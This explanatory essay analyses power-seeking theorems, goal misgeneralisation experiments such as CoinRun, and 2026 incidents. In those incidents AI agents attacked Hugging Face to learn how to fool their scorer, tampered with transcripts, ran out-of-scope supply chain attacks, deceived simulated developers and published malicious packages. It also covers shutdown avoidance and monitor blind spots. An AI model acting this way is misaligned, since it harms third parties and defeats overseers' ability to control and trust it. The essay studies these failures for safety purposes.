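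Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit the first two cases, because most actions close off some possibilities and open others. He also argues that many options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. He expects his results to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would also have all the options of every weaker position.

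### From shutdown to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the step from such theorems to the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity. He points out that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that agents would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to get it. Turner and colleagues' theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent that wants to save the whales could have reasons to do both.

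This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a proof of catastrophe. But shutdown avoidance would still be a serious problem even in an agent with fairly harmless aims, because people rely on being able to turn a system off when they find a mistake.

Thorstad also asks what happens if designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Similarly, if Pac-Man's ghost led to a choice of eight "game over" screens in different colours, eight of the ten final states would be on the left, and a symmetric draw would make dying optimal 80 per cent of the time.

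Anyone who accepts this result has to admit that designers could easily remove the threat. If the natural reply is right, and a sensible agent would see all the screens as much the same, then the number of states no longer supports any conclusion, including the original one about shutdown. The same problem arose with restaurants and cuisines, where restaurants played the role of states.

I expect most realistic goals to treat the screens alike. An AI that wanted paperclips would still avoid Dreamland, because it couldn't make any there. Its reason comes from the content of its goal, not the number of states. This is a better argument for shutdown avoidance than the theorem's, but it requires a premise about what goals training produces. An AI that cared most about following its developers' instructions would have a reason to shut down when they told it to.

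Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling itself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would describe someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

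He adds that a superintelligent AI would need far less than perfect training to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. His evidence here is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, a model well behind today's best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A system can give the right answer in conversation but act differently when carrying out a task, so experiments on how trained agents behave are better evidence. One refusal is weak evidence that AI systems will have good values, although the shuffling argument gives no reason to expect otherwise.

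### When goals come from training

Turner now says that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. In a memo criticising counting arguments about scheming, he joked that his two papers had made him an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. He thinks he was misled by the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. In the methods developers use, the reward mainly controls how strongly each update changes the network, so the trained network won't necessarily seek reward or anything else the reward function describes. Turner and Tadepalli had already made this point in a footnote.

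A random reward function is therefore a poor model of a random goal, which is itself a poor model of a trained goal. Figures such as two thirds or 99 per cent come from the symmetric draw, so they don't carry over to trained AI. Even if the vast majority of shuffles favour avoiding shutdown, training could still select against those goals, provided it includes situations in which they lead to different behaviour from the rest.

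Tarsney's result about options that expand in every direction still holds after this change, because it applies to every goal except complete indifference, whether the goal came from training, design or a random draw. The result still requires an agent that weighs outcomes consistently and can gain power while giving up little that it values. A trained AI might not weigh outcomes consistently, or it might care about how it gets power as well as what it could do with it. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a loss at all.

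## What training and testing leave open about an AI's goals

Researchers have to infer an AI's goals from what it does in situations where different goals lead to different actions, because its test scores don't reveal them. If no such situation comes up in training, an AI can get every training task right while pursuing a goal its developers never intended. Researchers first demonstrated this with small game-playing agents, and several incidents in 2026 gave them evidence about much larger systems.

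### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment in which an AI learned to go right instead of collecting a coin. In the video game CoinRun, the agent earns points only by reaching the coin, which is worth 10, and has to get past enemies and obstacles on the way. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still made its way skilfully to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

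The share of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of whether it seeks them, because an agent that simply runs right will bump into many of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repeat of the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept running to the right past it. Someone who saw only its success rate might have concluded that it was trying to reach the coin but often failed.

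The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply running right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So this small agent had learned two conflicting stand-ins for the coin, running right and reaching the wall. That fits Belrose and Pope's doubt that training fills a single slot with a goal.

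Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new setting, the agent earns little reward but still acts as if it were competently pursuing some other goal. To test for it, they compare how probable the agent's path is if it has a goal and if it has none. This requires a prior probability for every goal the agent might have, which is a measure over goals. They could supply one for a grid world in which the only possible goals were squares to reach. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that walked to where the goal used to be was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when they moved its starting point. They admit that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

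The agents in their other games learned simple stand-ins too. In one game, an agent earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The researchers trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues expect such stand-ins to correlate with the reward in training and to be easier to learn than the intended goal, for example because they are simpler or appear more often.

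### Moving the coin during training

Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it, and doing so in more levels increased the effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another repeat of the experiment, in which varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

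A rough calculation suggests how small a difference in reward was enough. If an agent that runs right gets about 55 per cent of randomly placed coins, and coins are placed randomly in 2 per cent of levels, it misses the reward in about 0.9 per cent of all levels. This mildly supports Carlsmith's hope that training will remove schemers because they do slightly worse, although he put their disadvantage at perhaps 0.1 per cent. The coin agent also had no representation of being in training, so it couldn't fake the intended behaviour.

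Some stand-ins are harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to that corner. When they widened the region in which the cheese could appear, the agent's results improved, but it kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

People who expect training to produce the wrong goals can point out that the coin agent did well throughout its training, and that nothing in its score showed it would ignore a moved coin. Critics of counting arguments answer that the agent learned one of the simplest rules available and that slightly more varied levels largely corrected the problem. Both descriptions of the experiment are right. For other systems, it matters whether developers will know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin's position mattered because they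 had fixed it themselves. The developers of an AI that does many kinds of office work would have to guess which of the many regularities in its training corresponds to the coin always being on the right.

### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. For their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

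Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. By mistake, some of these tasks were impossible. Many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had never implemented such a check, but the agents looked for a general method of fooling it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

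The agents seem to have been pursuing a proxy. A passing score normally means that a task has been solved, but when a task was impossible, the agents still pursued the score. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how this behaviour arose in training. A plausible explanation is that training had rewarded passing scores regardless of how the agents got them.

Wanting a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did either. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that the others could learn something, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do. Agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". Still, most of what the agents did on the board was aimed at passing their tests, which one would not expect if their goals had been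 drawn at random.

### Opposite results for the same two models

After the attack, OpenAI built a test that gives models difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether they go beyond the permitted targets. When OpenAI announced its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, it compared Astra's results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the experiments that led to the attack. OpenAI's safety report on Astra describes improvements at several stages, from choosing the initial training data to grading in reinforcement learning. OpenAI also simulated tens of thousands of its own coding tasks and flagged misbehaviour. The security company Socket gives the counts in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

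The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the same models in a simulated hacking exercise. Help Net Security reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's difficult or impossible tasks: cases in which the model exceeded its scope | 48% | 0% |
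| OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks: flags of severity three or higher | 73 | 34 |
| AISI's exercise: runs with a complete supply chain attack outside the scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra behaved better than the other model in OpenAI's tests but worse in AISI's. Some of the increase in AISI's exercise may reflect skill, since the figure counts completed attacks and a more capable model completes more of the attacks it starts. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned activity at a higher rate, including deceiving simulated developers with fake identities.

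Again, the models seem to have been pursuing the assigned task too hard. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply left the decision to its judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the exercise to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on other targets. So unclear instructions can explain only some of the attacks.

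AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so these aren't rates for the product customers use. It also warns that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Even so, the two sets of results suggest that OpenAI's training fixed the behaviour OpenAI measured but not a closely related one. In the coin game, varying the coin's position in part of the level fixed the agent's behaviour everywhere, but OpenAI's fix didn't extend to other behaviour in the same way.

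OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to doubts about whether current safeguards will be enough for future models. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's tests therefore revealed this fault before release. Withholding a model is the simplest form of selection, but it removes only one candidate and does not fix the cause of the fault.

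TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that by early December OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter safeguards against risky requests for help with hacking. A safeguard can block an action without making the model less inclined to attempt it, so we can't conclude from the release that training removed the fault.

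### Claude models on the real internet

Anthropic examined four similar failures, in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and at first Anthropic accepted that the model believed this. Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic now attributes the incident to recklessness and to biased reasoning,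 in which the model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, realised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Better instructions might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7, but would probably have done less to stop Mythos 5. Anyone who looked only at the two break-ins would have missed this difference.

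Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, so the behaviour doesn't look like the pursuit of arbitrary goals. It is less clear whether training rewarded the behaviour. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause, and biased reasoning didn't become more common during reinforcement learning. If the rewards directly encouraged biased reasoning, one would expect it to increase.

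The incidents exposed a gap in Anthropic's testing, which had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic has since built a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30 per cent. Anthropic thinks that changes in training explain the improvement, and it found that more alignment training reduces biased reasoning in a separate test. The improvement is partial at best, and it is hard to measure because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

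AISI had its own incident during a routine test with live internet access, in which it found 19 out-of-scope actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The instructions named the networks to attack and several that were off limits, but OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI's explanation was that the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective. The pattern extends beyond a few accidents, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

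### Repairing failures that people can measure

Developers can often reduce a failure once they have a good test for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to do this. They chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, power-seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small language model. The agents had about 30 minutes of training on one processor for each attempt, and up to 48 hours in all.

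On each test, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 60 to 80 out of 100 has closed half the gap to 100. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests of the same failure. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two tests and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.57, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, which is 0.4. If a method doesn't improve the score on one of the tests, its geometric mean is zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by fixing only one version of the failure.

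For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on another test that the agents never saw. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for more testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so variety in the selection made the difference, as it did with the coin.

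The best automated methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures the researchers had proposed ideas for. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4 per cent of 1,601 recorded runs in which the agents cheated. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score, and others hid a step that broke the rules.

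In an early trial, about 2,400 training examples brought a much larger model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, close to the released model's scores on the same ten failures. So selection can substantially reduce a known failure with relatively few examples. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that are easy to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about alignment research that is hard to check, whose results could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that their next model was safe.

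### Failures that nobody could correct afterwards

These repairs all came after somebody noticed the failure. The LessWrong commenters who thought a seed AI would try to take over the first time anyone ran it had in mind a failure that nobody could repair, because the AI might, for example, disable everyone who could shut it down or retrain it.

People were still able to respond to the incidents of 2026. AISI, for example, stopped all its runs within an hour of the alarm. Milder versions of the behavior had also appeared earlier. Anthropic had already described less severe recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, and OpenAI says its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. These cases support the view that milder failures come before serious ones, although the serious incident still happened in both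 cases.

Low failure rates can also be misleading. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad as the four incidents. Those took place in seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million, although the search may have missed some cases. Yet in the replica, Mythos 5 was willing to act harmfully about 80 per cent of the time. The incidents were rare largely because the models were rarely in similar situations.

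If an AI passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, they would need about three million tests without a failure, drawn from the same range of situations it will meet in use. Developers can do without such proof when a failure is correctable, because they can learn from the first failure what to test next. If a failure can't be corrected, they need to know in advance which situation would cause it. According to AISI, how to spot failures that haven't occurred in earlier models is an urgent and open technical question.

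People who think the problem is manageable can rely on other barriers as well as tests. Anthropic says that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviours seen in its incidents, and that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended. But its separate monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. AISI warns that containment and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

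How worrying this is depends on the kind of failure one expects. An AI that pursues its task too hard has no reason to behave better in tests than elsewhere, so varied tests have a fair chance of exposing it. A schemer, meaning an AI with hidden long-term aims, would try to pass them. None of the 2026 incidents clearly involved a schemer. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack tampered with their own transcripts, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, they reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. This is evidence that current training produces overzealous agents more often than schemers, but it is modest evidence, because a schemer waiting for a better opportunity wouldn't have caused an incident yet.
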